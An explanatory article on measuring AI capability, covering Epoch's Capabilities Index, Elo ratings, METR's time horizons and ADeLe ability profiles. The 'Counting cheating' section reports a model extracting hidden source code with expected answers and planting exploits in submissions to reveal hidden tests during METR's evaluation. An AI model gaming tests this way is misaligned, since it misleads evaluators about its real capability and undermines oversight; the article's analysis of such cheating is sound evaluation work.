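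Claude models did better than predicted on coding and worse than predicted on images. Google's models showed the opposite pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench, an image benchmark. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and less for images, while Google DeepMind does the reverse.

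Errors like these won't average out if the collection of benchmarks favors one kind of task. Adding five more coding benchmarks would probably raise every Claude model's value relative to the Gemini models, and adding five image benchmarks would probably lower it. A second number for each model could capture some of this pattern, but then the models would no longer have a single ranking.

### Scores near 0 and 100%

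Difficulty is especially hard to estimate for new benchmarks that nearly every model fails. Suppose the best model has a capability of 2 and scores 2% on such a benchmark. Several combinations of slope and difficulty fit that score, including a slope of 1 with a difficulty of 5.9 and a slope of 4 with a difficulty of about 3. A model of capability 4 would score about 13% in the first case and 98% in the second. Choosing between them requires results from models that do reasonably well, and for a new benchmark there may not be any yet.

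Ho and colleagues accept this criticism. They think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, and they report much wider error bars for those estimates. A claim based on this kind of fit that today's models are far below the level of a new benchmark therefore deserves some suspicion.

Epoch AI applies a stricter rule to models, including one only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. If a model qualifies, its other scores count too. The rule guards against ceiling and floor effects, but it would exclude a model that scored above 90% on all but three of its benchmarks, even if it were the best model tested. The index can therefore rank the strongest models only if people keep producing benchmarks hard enough that these models score below 90%.

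Perfect scores cause a more technical problem. The Bayesian fit assumes less random variation near the ends of the range than in the middle. If a benchmark's results typically vary by 10 points around an expected score of 50%, they should vary by only about 2 points around an expected score of 99%. Epoch AI models this with a beta distribution, which can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so the fit replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%.

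Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, argues that the replacement for perfect scores affects the results. A short calculation shows how it could. On the benchmark with 10 points of variation, recording a model's perfect score as 99.99% instead of 99.9% would make the evidence for an expected score of 99% over one of 95% about nine times as strong. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, those two expected scores correspond to capabilities about 8 index points apart. A model's many other scores will limit the effect on its final value, but the choice matters most for the leading models, which people watch most closely, because they get the most perfect scores.

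### Which benchmarks count, and how often

The choice of benchmarks indirectly sets the weights in this index, whereas the designers of the Intelligence Index set theirs by hand. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. Suppose a model's coding results suggest a capability of 3, its translation results suggest 1, and the two benchmarks have equal weight. The estimate will be about 2. Splitting the coding benchmark this way would raise the estimate to about 2.3, even though the model's answers haven't changed.

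Something similar happens even when no one splits a benchmark on purpose. The 38 benchmarks include four sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath. They range from school arithmetic to research-level problems, so they aren't duplicates, but they still give mathematics four places in the table. Ho and colleagues say that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They reply that users can choose their own benchmarks or give more weight to the ones they trust. That helps a buyer with a particular purpose, but it means there is no longer one general number for everyone.

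They also tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by repeating the fit 100 times with a random share of the benchmarks removed. The leading models improved by 0.55 units a year in the main analysis. Across the repeats, the median was 0.54 and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend evidently doesn't depend on a handful of benchmarks. The test provides weaker evidence about the order of two models with close scores, and it can't detect a bias that all 38 benchmarks share. For example, if none of them measures how well a model handles a month-long project, removing some at random won't reveal that gap.

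Developers may also train their models with particular benchmarks in mind. To test for this, Ho and colleagues compared recent benchmarks on which a major AI company had published a result with those on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the published group, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress at the usual rate. Random divisions of the same benchmarks often produced differences that large, so the result isn't statistically significant. The comparison could still have missed a real effect, because companies publish results on many benchmarks that they have not specially trained for, which would dilute it. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index makes those models look closer to the leaders than they are.

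### Where the scores come from

Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself with a consistent setup, but the results it takes from other sources use different scaffolds, which can affect a model's estimated capability.

Ho and colleagues limit the problem by leaving out the many specialised agents that developers have built for SWE-bench Verified. These agents rarely have results on other benchmarks, so they would add little to the fit, and they could make a model look more capable than it generally is. When a model has several results from different setups, Ho and colleagues keep the highest. As with best-scaffold scores in general, this favours models that more people have tested, partly through chance. If five testers each measure a model with a few points of random error, the highest result will usually be above the model's true score.

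Developers can also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI says that relying on developers' reports alone could bias the index, and that its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce the problem because they include unflattering results. This is a reasonable answer for well-known models, but a weaker one for a new model whose first scores come mostly from its developer. Such a model's index value may fall as independent results arrive. A model's value can also change without any new results of its own, because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together.

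### Single questions or benchmark averages

Researchers normally apply item response theory to individual questions, as Sun and colleagues did when they looked for gaps in benchmarks. Ho and colleagues instead use each model's average score on a benchmark, so a model's results on MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions become a single percentage.

Splitting a benchmark in two doesn't change a fit to single questions, because the questions and answers stay the same. The fit can also expose faulty questions. If strong models get a question wrong more often than weak ones, the answer key may be wrong, and an average would hide this pattern.

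Results on individual questions also show how precise each score is. For a model that gets half the questions right, chance alone produces a typical error of about 9 percentage points on a 30-question test and less than half a point on a 16,000-question test. The original least-squares fit treated both scores as equally reliable. The Bayesian version estimates a separate amount of noise for each benchmark, which partly makes up for the missing question-level results.

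The main argument for averages is that they are more widely available than question-level results, which Ho and colleagues say are unavailable for many benchmarks. They say that using averages let them cover more benchmarks, over a wider range of difficulty, than earlier work with item response theory. That range matters more than detail about individual questions for a chart that runs from GPT-4 to the present. Ho and colleagues would still like to use question-level data once enough of it is available.

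Doing so would still leave the problem of weights. If every question counted equally, MMLU would count more than 500 times as much as a 30-question mathematics competition.

### Elo ratings and the same equation

On LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers, the Elo equation turns the votes into ratings, with a rival model in place of the benchmark:

P(A beats B) = σ(C_A − C_B)

Every comparison has a slope of 1. On the Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. Like the index, Elo ratings have an arbitrary zero and require matchups that connect all the competitors. If the models in one group were compared only with each other, the votes couldn't show how they compared with the rest.

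Ho and colleagues mention that chess puzzles, like players, have Elo ratings. This puts players and puzzles on one scale, as the index does with models and benchmarks.

Ratings from votes measure what voters prefer, which may be a friendlier or better-formatted answer rather than a more accurate one. The ratings also don't show how difficult the tasks were, and they require a steady supply of new votes, whereas the index reuses existing test results. Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that report Elo ratings, such as WebDev Arena, because the index needs scores between 0 and 1.

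Epoch AI now publishes the probability that one model is more capable than another by any amount, which readers used to Elo could easily misread as a chance of winning. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. In Elo terms, a 72% chance of winning is a substantial lead of about 164 points, but Astra's 72% does not measure the size of its lead. If the fit had enough data to be very precise, the probability could be 99% for two models whose expected scores differ by less than a point on every benchmark.

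## Difficulty measured in human working time

Difficulty estimates based on models' results depend on which models are included, and their unit means little outside the test. METR avoids both problems by measuring how long tasks take people. Its 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate.

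Longer tasks should be harder because they give a model more chances to make a mistake. AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with single steps, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it has an 80% chance of finishing a 22-step task and a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step one.

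### From timed people to a horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks with clear instructions and a result that a program can mark. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could finish them in an hour by doing one each.

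Typically, about four skilled people then attempt each task and are timed. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task's length is two hours.

Next, METR puts the model in a scaffold and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers check the runs for cheating and for cases where the model ran out of budget. METR then fits a success curve to the results:

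P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope. This is a logistic curve with log₂ t as the difficulty and log₂ h as the capability. Each time t doubles, the log-odds of success fall by β.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks at each of five lengths, six times each, with these invented results:

| Human time | Successes in 60 runs | Success rate | Log-odds |
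|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 55 | 92% | 2.4 |
| 16 minutes | 46 | 77% | 1.2 |
| 64 minutes | 30 | 50% | 0 |
| 256 minutes | 14 | 23% | −1.2 |
| 1,024 minutes | 5 | 8% | −2.4 |

Task length doubles twice from each row to the next, and the log-odds of success fall by 1.2, so β is 0.6 per doubling. The curve crosses 50% at 64 minutes, so the 50% horizon is 64 minutes. A success rate of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3, doublings shorter. That is 64/2^2.3, or about 13 minutes.

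Many of METR's tasks are closely related, so it gives each task in a large family less weight. A family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get a range for each horizon, METR randomly resamples the families, tasks and runs many times and repeats the fit each time.

### What the unit gains

A task that took people two hours has a difficulty of two hours on this scale, whichever models attempt it. METR can fit each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores, although it can on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two models can also be placed on the scale without attempting any of the same tasks, as long as people have been timed on the tasks each model attempted.

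Human working time also has a meaning outside the test, since most people have some idea of what a two-hour job is. Time has a true zero, so ratios between durations are meaningful, but a model with twice the time horizon may not be twice as capable.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, though it is sometimes misread as how long the model can work alone. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do half of all two-hour jobs.

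### The tasks and the results

The original suite had 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228. The change moved most of the estimates (these are 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets):

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
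| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

(These figures predate March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its fitting that had affected its measurements.)

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and GPT-4's fell by 35%, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. The doubling time for the leading models' horizon since 2023 also fell, from 165 days on the original suite to 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which can happen when there is no strict rule for choosing tasks.

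The measure is weakest for long tasks. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Once a model's horizon passes eight hours, the result therefore depends heavily on estimates of how long the work would take people. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

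*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Astra's horizon is thus well beyond what the previous suite could measure.

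### One horizon leaves out the slope

On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Opus's 50% horizon is more than double GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon is only two minutes longer. Someone who can easily check the work and try again would see a big improvement, while someone who needs the model to succeed four times out of five would barely notice one.

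Two horizons are enough to calculate the slope, β. Opus's horizons are 3.4 doublings apart, which gives a β of about 0.41. GPT-5's are 2.5 doublings apart, which gives about 0.56, so Opus has the flatter curve.

Both curves are much flatter than the chain of risky steps would predict. In that account, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, because 22 steps is about a third of 69. Opus would then have an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but its actual one is 27 minutes. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so a model fails some short tasks and solves some long ones.

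Much of the apparent difference between the two models' slopes may be noise, though. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They fitted the curves on some task families and tested the predictions on others. On 11 of 12 measures, the predictions were better when every model had the same slope than when each had its own. A chart with a single slope would still need to include its value, because a 50% horizon alone doesn't show how short a task must be for the model to do it reliably.

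Higher reliability is even harder to measure. Extending Opus's curve to 99% reliability gives a time horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the method to other benchmarks. When METR has results for individual tasks, or for groups such as easy, medium and hard, it can fit both the horizon and the slope. When it has only an overall percentage, it assumes a slope of about 0.6, the average on its own tasks.

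The assumed slope can change the estimated horizon a lot. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people an hour and a model scores 80%. Its 50% horizon is about 5 hours with a slope of 0.6, but more than 10 hours with Opus's slope of 0.41.

METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other domains, but at different absolute levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a model's horizons on two kinds of work differed by a factor of 1,000 and the longer was four hours, the shorter would be about 14 seconds. A model's time horizon, when given without a domain, is its horizon on METR's mix of software tasks.

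Even within AI research, real work gives a different picture. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we treat each band as a single task length at its geometric midpoint, a logistic curve through the October figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes. That would mean a doubling time of about five months, but this estimate is very rough because each curve is based on only two points.

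In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates how long a real research task AI can handle. The gap, between about two hours and a working week, is large. Part of it arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can mark them. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and succeed substantially less often when their work is marked holistically.

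Some of the gap, though probably not all of it, may also come from whose working time is counted. METR times people who are new to the project, while an estimate for in-house research may be based on how long an experienced colleague would take. If so, a task that takes two hours for someone who knows the code and eight for a newcomer would count as two hours in OpenAI's table and eight on METR's scale.

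### Counting cheating

A horizon also depends on what counts as success. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

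METR estimated Sol's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, rising from the lowest estimate to the highest would take well over a year.

The range looks less extreme when expressed as a difference in success rates. If the slope were 0.4, moving the horizon from 11.3 to 270 hours would require the success rate on 11.3-hour tasks to rise from 50% to about 86%. When the curve is flat, a moderate difference in success rate produces a very large difference in hours. The two higher figures are also extrapolations, since the suite's longest tasks take people about 30 hours.

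No obvious way to score a cheating run measures capability well. Counting it as a failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the run out would be reasonable if cheating were unrelated to difficulty, but a model may cheat most on the tasks it can't solve, and then the remaining tasks are too easy. It would be best to have the model retry the task with no way to cheat. METR also thinks the scaffold's prompts can affect how often models cheat.

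### Whose working time

The skilled professionals METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they are not familiar with the particular project. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take in a normal job.

Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate of the working time for 29% of the tasks, because it had either no measured time or too few successes.

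Another difficulty is that the published task lengths leave out failed attempts. METR excluded them because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. If two people finish a task in two and eight hours and a third gives up after ten, the published length is four hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. But the third person's attempt is some evidence that the task takes longer than that.

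ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with such uncertainties included. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and treating the human times as uncertain widened the intervals by 14%. The largest change, a factor of 2.3, came from assuming that all the times were off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from each other. Under that assumption, the horizon for Opus 4.5 on the original suite could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 hours.

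The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense, because if everyone METR timed took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would double but the growth rate would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the chart would understate progress. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

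### Equal times, unequal difficulty

Even a perfect measurement of human time would leave much of a model's success unexplained. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR's GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at the horizon therefore mostly reflects differences between tasks, so a user can't count on fixing a failure by running the model again.

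Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. That share would be about 60% if task length and the model's overall capability explained everything except luck.

They also tested whether difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time by fitting a flexible curve that could rise or stay level but not fall. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Within that range, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, so human time is a poor guide to which ones a model will solve. This mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, whose time horizons fall there. Curves with the flat stretch predicted unseen task families better than a straight line on all 12 measures, though on some of them the advantage was small enough to be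 chance.

The link between human time and difficulty can be even weaker in other domains. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main comparison if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25. At that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 32% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 14% at a slope of 0.6. Nguyen and Fithian cite weak links for questions about videos and for a broad range of labour-market tasks. One plausible reason for the weak link with video is that a long recording takes a long time to watch even if the question is easy.

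Some work may be hard for models for reasons that have little to do with length. In METR's November update, models scored philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. Models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models. That 54-point gap is far larger than the 11-point gap between OpenAI's two time bands in October, although the kinds of task may also differ in length.

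Features such as whether the agent can check its own score, or whether the task needs a new idea, have so far explained very little about the failures in METR's suite that human working time doesn't explain. The only feature with some support is whether the agent can finish the task by combining approaches it already knows, and that evidence is weak. Nearly all of the tasks are software problems that a program can mark, so they may be too similar to show which features matter.

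### From models' results to human time

Timing people is slow and expensive, so it would help to predict how long they take from models' results. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tried this by combining item response theory with METR's human times. They pooled results on METR's original 170 tasks with results on four other benchmarks, covering software repair, machine learning, office work and cybersecurity. From these they estimated a difficulty and a slope for each task and a capability for each model. They then fitted a straight line relating the estimated difficulty of METR's tasks to the logarithm of their human times.

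The line fitted well, with an R² of 0.81. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three units harder than a ten-minute one should take people nearly two hours. The line also gives a predicted time for any task in the other benchmarks, even one nobody has timed.

An R² of 0.81 on a logarithmic scale still allows sizeable errors for individual tasks. If the times typically differed from their average by a factor of eight, the predictions would typically be off by a factor of about 2.5. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is a further problem, because many different human times in that range correspond to roughly the same difficulty.

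BRIDGE also loses part of the advantage of measuring difficulty in human time, because its difficulty estimates again depend on which models attempted the tasks. Liu and colleagues find that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months. They describe this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because the calibration used METR's tasks, times and results.

Ho and colleagues made a similar link between whole models instead of single tasks. They compared the capability estimates from their 38 benchmarks with METR's horizons, using about 60% of the models that had both to fit a line and the rest to check it. The R² was 0.85, and the resulting formula, with the horizon in minutes, is

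horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Applying it to their published capability values gives:

| Model | Capability C | Predicted horizon | METR's original estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 56 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 min | 86 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 94 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 138 min |

The formula gets the order of these five models right and is never off by much more than a factor of two. It gives a rough horizon for a model that METR hasn't tested. An increase of 0.19 in C corresponds to a doubling of the horizon. Combining benchmarks worked better than using them individually. The median R² across the 18 benchmarks with enough data to compare was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.

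Newer models are better at almost everything, so any two reasonable measures of AI progress will rise together. The high correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the two scales measure the same thing. A stricter test would compare models released at about the same time. Claude Opus 4 and o3 came out within weeks of each other. The formula gives o3 a horizon two and a half times as long as Claude Opus 4's, but METR's estimates for the two models differ by less than 10%.

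Nguyen and Fithian found a much closer match within METR's own data. They estimated each model's capability from its results and rescaled the estimates to fit METR's published horizons as closely as possible. METR's horizons matched these rescaled estimates almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and more closely than they matched the horizons Nguyen and Fithian had estimated with the flat stretch included. METR's published figure may therefore work best as a capability estimate expressed in hours and minutes. For a model in the flat stretch, the stated time can be well off even if the capability estimate is sound.

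## Difficulty rated by the abilities a task demands

If a legal question and a long sum each take a person ten minutes, they are equally difficult when measured by human working time. But a model that knows no law will fail only the legal question. A tester can instead rate a task's difficulty separately for each ability it requires. Each model then gets a score for each ability, and this set of scores is called an ability profile.

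Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate a task's difficulty by the abilities it demands, using a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). Their paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, appeared in *Nature* about a year after they posted a preprint with the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025).

### From rated questions to a profile

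The method starts with 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands, each with a scale from 0 (none) to 5 or more and three example tasks for every level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A 19th rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

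Suppose Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for it might get a 4 for understanding minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used all 18 rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then reached a consensus. GPT-4o matched that consensus about as well as the people had matched each other, with averages of 0.86 and 0.83 respectively on indices where 1 is perfect agreement.

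The next step is to find a model's score for each ability. A model may fail a question that needs some chemistry because the logic is too hard, so Zhou and colleagues use only the questions on which no other demand has a higher rating. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve. The ability score is the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. (In practice they use the area under the curve, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did for capability. The two are about equal if the curve starts near 100%.)

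Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences this way. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would bring that percentage below 40%, but the ability score would stay at 4.3, because the success rate at each level wouldn't change.

### Two systems with the same average

We can predict how a system will do on a new task by comparing its profile with the task's demands. Suppose only logic and chemistry matter. System R scores 5 for logic and 2 for chemistry, and system C scores 2 for logic and 5 for chemistry, so both average 3.5.

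Zhou and colleagues give a simple formula for the comparison. It puts the gap between each ability and its demand into the standard logistic curve, then averages the resulting chances. With a geometric mean, it predicts:

| Task | Logic demand | Chemistry demand | R's chance | C's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzle | 4 | 1 | 73% | 34% |
| Chemistry question | 1 | 4 | 34% | 73% |
| Hard problem in both | 4 | 4 | 30% | 30% |

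On the logic puzzle, R is one level above both demands, so it has a 73% chance of meeting each. C has a 12% chance of meeting the logic demand and a 98% chance of meeting the chemistry demand, for a geometric mean of 34%. Both systems would score 54% on a test with equal numbers of puzzles and chemistry questions, even though they mostly succeed on different questions.

The full formula averages over all 18 ratings and a term for guessing, and this averaging can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a system is three levels below what a question demands on one ability and three levels above on the other 17. Its chance on the weak ability is 5%, but the geometric mean of all 18 chances is 81%. That is far too high if the question can't be answered without the weak ability.

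For their main results, Zhou and colleagues instead use a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees. They train a separate forest for each model on the 19 ratings of each question and whether the model got it right, so the forest can learn which demands matter most for that model.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested the predictions on 15 models, from OpenAI's old Babbage-002, which got 10% of the questions right, to its reasoning model o1, which got 84%. They compared the ratings with two methods that predict success from the text of the question. One uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and the other uses a small Llama model fine-tuned for the task.

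The table shows how often each method gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
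| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama separates successes from failures as well as the ratings do, but its probabilities are less accurate, with an average error of about 4 percentage points compared with 1 for the ratings. The ratings have a clearer advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the embeddings do no better than guessing.

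The ratings also lose accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks, especially for reasoning models. The figure for o1 falls from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710, while GPT-4o's falls only from 0.882 to 0.826. For work unlike any of the 20 benchmarks, accuracy is likely to be closer to the bottom row of the table.

*ADeLe*, a summary of the study by Microsoft, one of the organisations behind it, claims about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This appears to be the 0.88 score for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. If so, the figure isn't the share of correct predictions and doesn't apply to unfamiliar tasks.

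The figures in the table are from the preprint, but the main results seem to have changed little in the published version, which gives 0.881 instead of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. The published version adds tests with two other models as raters, an analysis of the effects of altering the ratings, and a review of 20 more benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning. It also compares the rubrics with other ways of classifying tasks. With the simple averaging formula, the ADeLe ratings reached 0.757 at best, compared with 0.700 for ratings based on Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals.

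Zhou and colleagues found that six of the 19 ratings were enough to reach 0.742 on unfamiliar benchmarks, almost as good as all 19, so good predictions don't show that there are 18 separate abilities. The ratings for unusualness, length and unguessability, which don't describe abilities, reached 0.742 on familiar tasks when used alone, but only 0.644 on unfamiliar benchmarks. The ability ratings therefore seem to add information that is useful on new material, but a much shorter list might provide most of it.

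### What existing benchmarks measure

Before any model takes a benchmark, the ratings also show what it demands. Zhou and colleagues looked for two faults. A benchmark lacks specificity if it demands abilities it isn't supposed to measure, and it lacks sensitivity if it covers only a narrow range of the ability it is supposed to measure.

Many benchmarks had at least one of these faults. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also demands considerable competence in most of the other abilities, so a model could fail it for lack of knowledge and appear to be bad at logic. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time (TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA) have too narrow a range of demands to show much about how models perform as the problems get harder. Some abilities hardly appear in any of the benchmarks. Only about 300 of the 16,108 questions were usable for measuring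 how well models understand other minds, so those scores are less certain.

This helps explain why researchers disagree about whether models can reason. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another, because the second demands much more.

The profiles also show that larger models mainly have more knowledge. Models trained to reason step by step do better on logic and mathematics, and also on picking out relevant information and understanding other minds.

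### Progress over time

In 2026, researchers used ADeLe profiles of 21 models to chart progress by release date. They combined the 18 scales into ten groups and fitted a straight line through the leading models in each. Scores rose in all ten groups, with no sign of levelling off. On the scale for length, each level represents about a tenfold increase in human working time over most of the range, so a straight line means exponential growth in that time. This agrees with METR's trend, although the two scales measure time differently.

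The researchers also placed school students on the same scales, using 183 questions from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. In the seven groups they could compare, the leading models overtook a 13- or 14-year-old at about the top 20% between mid-2023 and mid-2024.

The most recent scores are less reliable. The leading models now score above 5 in every group, but the battery has no questions rated above 5. If a model still gets most level 5 questions right, its results can't show where its success rate would fall to 50%. The fitting method therefore assumes that success falls to zero at level 20 and gives that assumption half of the total weight. The chart also leaves out Claude models, and none of the questions involve images or tools.

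### Matching models to jobs

Employers could use profiles to decide which work to give to AI. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six kinds of work what their jobs require. Each employee chose five important activities. For each activity, they picked the five most essential abilities from a list of 18 and divided 100 points among them.

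The list emphasizes memory, planning and social skills more than ADeLe's does. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each rated almost 20,000 benchmark questions on all 18 abilities. The two models' ratings had almost no correlation (0.09 or less) for two abilities. The first was attention and inhibitory control, which includes ignoring distractions, and the second was prospective memory, which means remembering to do something later. Prunty and colleagues dropped both. The study therefore gives no direct score for prospective memory, although some jobs depend on it.

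Correlations for the other 16 abilities ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. Many of these abilities tended to appear in the same questions, which made it hard to tell which one a system lacked. Prunty and colleagues therefore merged them into eight. No question reached level 5 on any of the eight, and few reached level 4, so the profiles provide little evidence about the most demanding work.

The study measures how well a system suits an activity by taking a weighted geometric mean of the system's ability scores, with the employees' points as weights. An employer can use the result to choose which tasks to try first, but not to tell whether a system is good enough for a task, because the employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the task required.

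The systems' scores varied more across abilities than across model families, and the different kinds of work relied on a similar core of abilities. This suggests that profiles may be more useful for deciding which tasks to give to AI than for choosing which company's AI to buy.

### How independent the scales are

ADeLe's main claimed advantage over scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index is that a model's scores don't depend on the other models tested. This holds as long as the questions, ratings and fitting method stay the same, because an ADeLe profile uses only one model's results.

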